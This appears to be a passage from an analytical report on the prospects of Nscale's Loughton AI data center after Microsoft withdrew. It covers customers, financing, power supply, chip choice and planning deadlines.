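Loughton's main attraction is its location. Vickers notes that AI companies want to be near London's internet exchanges and its technology and financial firms. Banks and public bodies may also want their data processed in Britain. The government could take some of the site for researchers, though it has shown no sign of planning to.

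Anthropic is a less obvious candidate, despite being one of Nscale's two largest customers. In September it exercised a right to negotiate for a second building at Nscale's West Virginia campus. It evidently wants more computing power, but on a larger scale than Loughton can offer.

Any customer would want a credible date for electricity before signing a lease, and Nscale would not want to pay for a temporary power station without a tenant. Nscale could break this deadlock by getting permission and a gas connection offer at its own expense, which would cost far less than building the station. A customer could then sign a contract that depended on Nscale finishing the work on time.

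### Finance without Microsoft's contract

Nscale has money it could spend on these first steps. *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $3.36bn in September 2026, slightly less than the $3.5bn it wanted, with $1bn from Nvidia still to come. Nscale also has a $900m credit facility for use across its sites. The $1.4bn loan it signed in February covers computing clusters in the UK and three other countries, Data Centre Review reports, but that loan is for chips, which are of no use at Loughton yet.

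Nscale has other loans tied to particular sites, such as its projects in Texas and North Carolina, so Loughton would probably need its own. Without Microsoft's rent as security, a lender would charge more or refuse.

Nscale could spend money from its planned stock market listing on Loughton, since Rijo reports that the prospectus allows spending on data center projects generally. But it needs the money more urgently for the Anthropic contract, which still had no financing agreement in November, according to ServerNews. Investors were also becoming more cautious about neoclouds. Dina reported that CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in one week in October and that the Australian company Firmus had abandoned its own listing.

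Nscale can probably afford to keep the Loughton project going, but it has little reason to start spending heavily there while a much larger contract is at risk.

### Whether the chips would still make sense

The GB300s that Nscale specified in September 2025 would be a poor choice for a new data center opening in 2029, and a worse one in the 2030s. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and Nscale had decided to use Vera Rubin chips at Loughton before Microsoft left. Nscale loses nothing by changing again if it has not bought GB300s for the site, and it can use any it has bought elsewhere.

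The building is harder to change. Nvidia said in 2025 that racks it planned for 2027 would draw about 600 kW each, more than four times as much as a GB300 rack. The 43.5 MW that would have run 320 GB300 racks could power only 72 of the newer ones. Each newer rack would also need much heavier cooling and electrical equipment, and Nscale would have to design the building for it. Nscale therefore has a good reason not to settle the interior design until it knows the opening date.

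Later chips do more work for each unit of electricity, so a delayed Loughton could be more powerful than the computer Microsoft agreed to lease. The number 23,040 would no longer mean much, and Nscale would have to compare the new design with whatever else had opened by then to support the claim that Loughton is Britain's largest AI supercomputer.

### Signs that the project is moving or has been dropped

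A small first stage by about 2029 looks possible if UK Power Networks can supply it or Nscale gets permission for fuel cells. The full 50 MW before the grid connection looks unlikely, mainly because Nscale would need a gas supply, a permit and a customer at about the same time. The following events would be better evidence than another statement of commitment:

- **A planning application for generators or fuel cells.** The district council would publish it, including the amount of power and the air-quality study.
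- **An environmental permit application.** The Environment Agency normally consults the public on large combustion plants, so this would be hard to miss.
- **A signed gas connection or equipment order.** Cadent keeps its customers confidential, but Bloom is a listed company and often announces large orders.
- **A named customer or a loan for the site.** Either would suggest that someone outside Nscale had examined the power plan and believed it.

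If Ofgem introduces its proposed fee for places in the connection queue, Nscale may also have to decide whether to put at least £21m at risk for Loughton. Giving up the connection or selling the land would strongly suggest that Nscale had dropped the project.

The planning permission sets another deadline. A developer with outline permission normally has three years to submit the remaining details and must start work within two years of the last approval. Loughton's permission dates from 2024, so Nscale would probably have to start by about 2029, before the grid can supply the site. Digging a short foundation trench can be enough to stop a permission from expiring, so the first construction work at Loughton may be evidence only that Nscale wants to keep the option to build.
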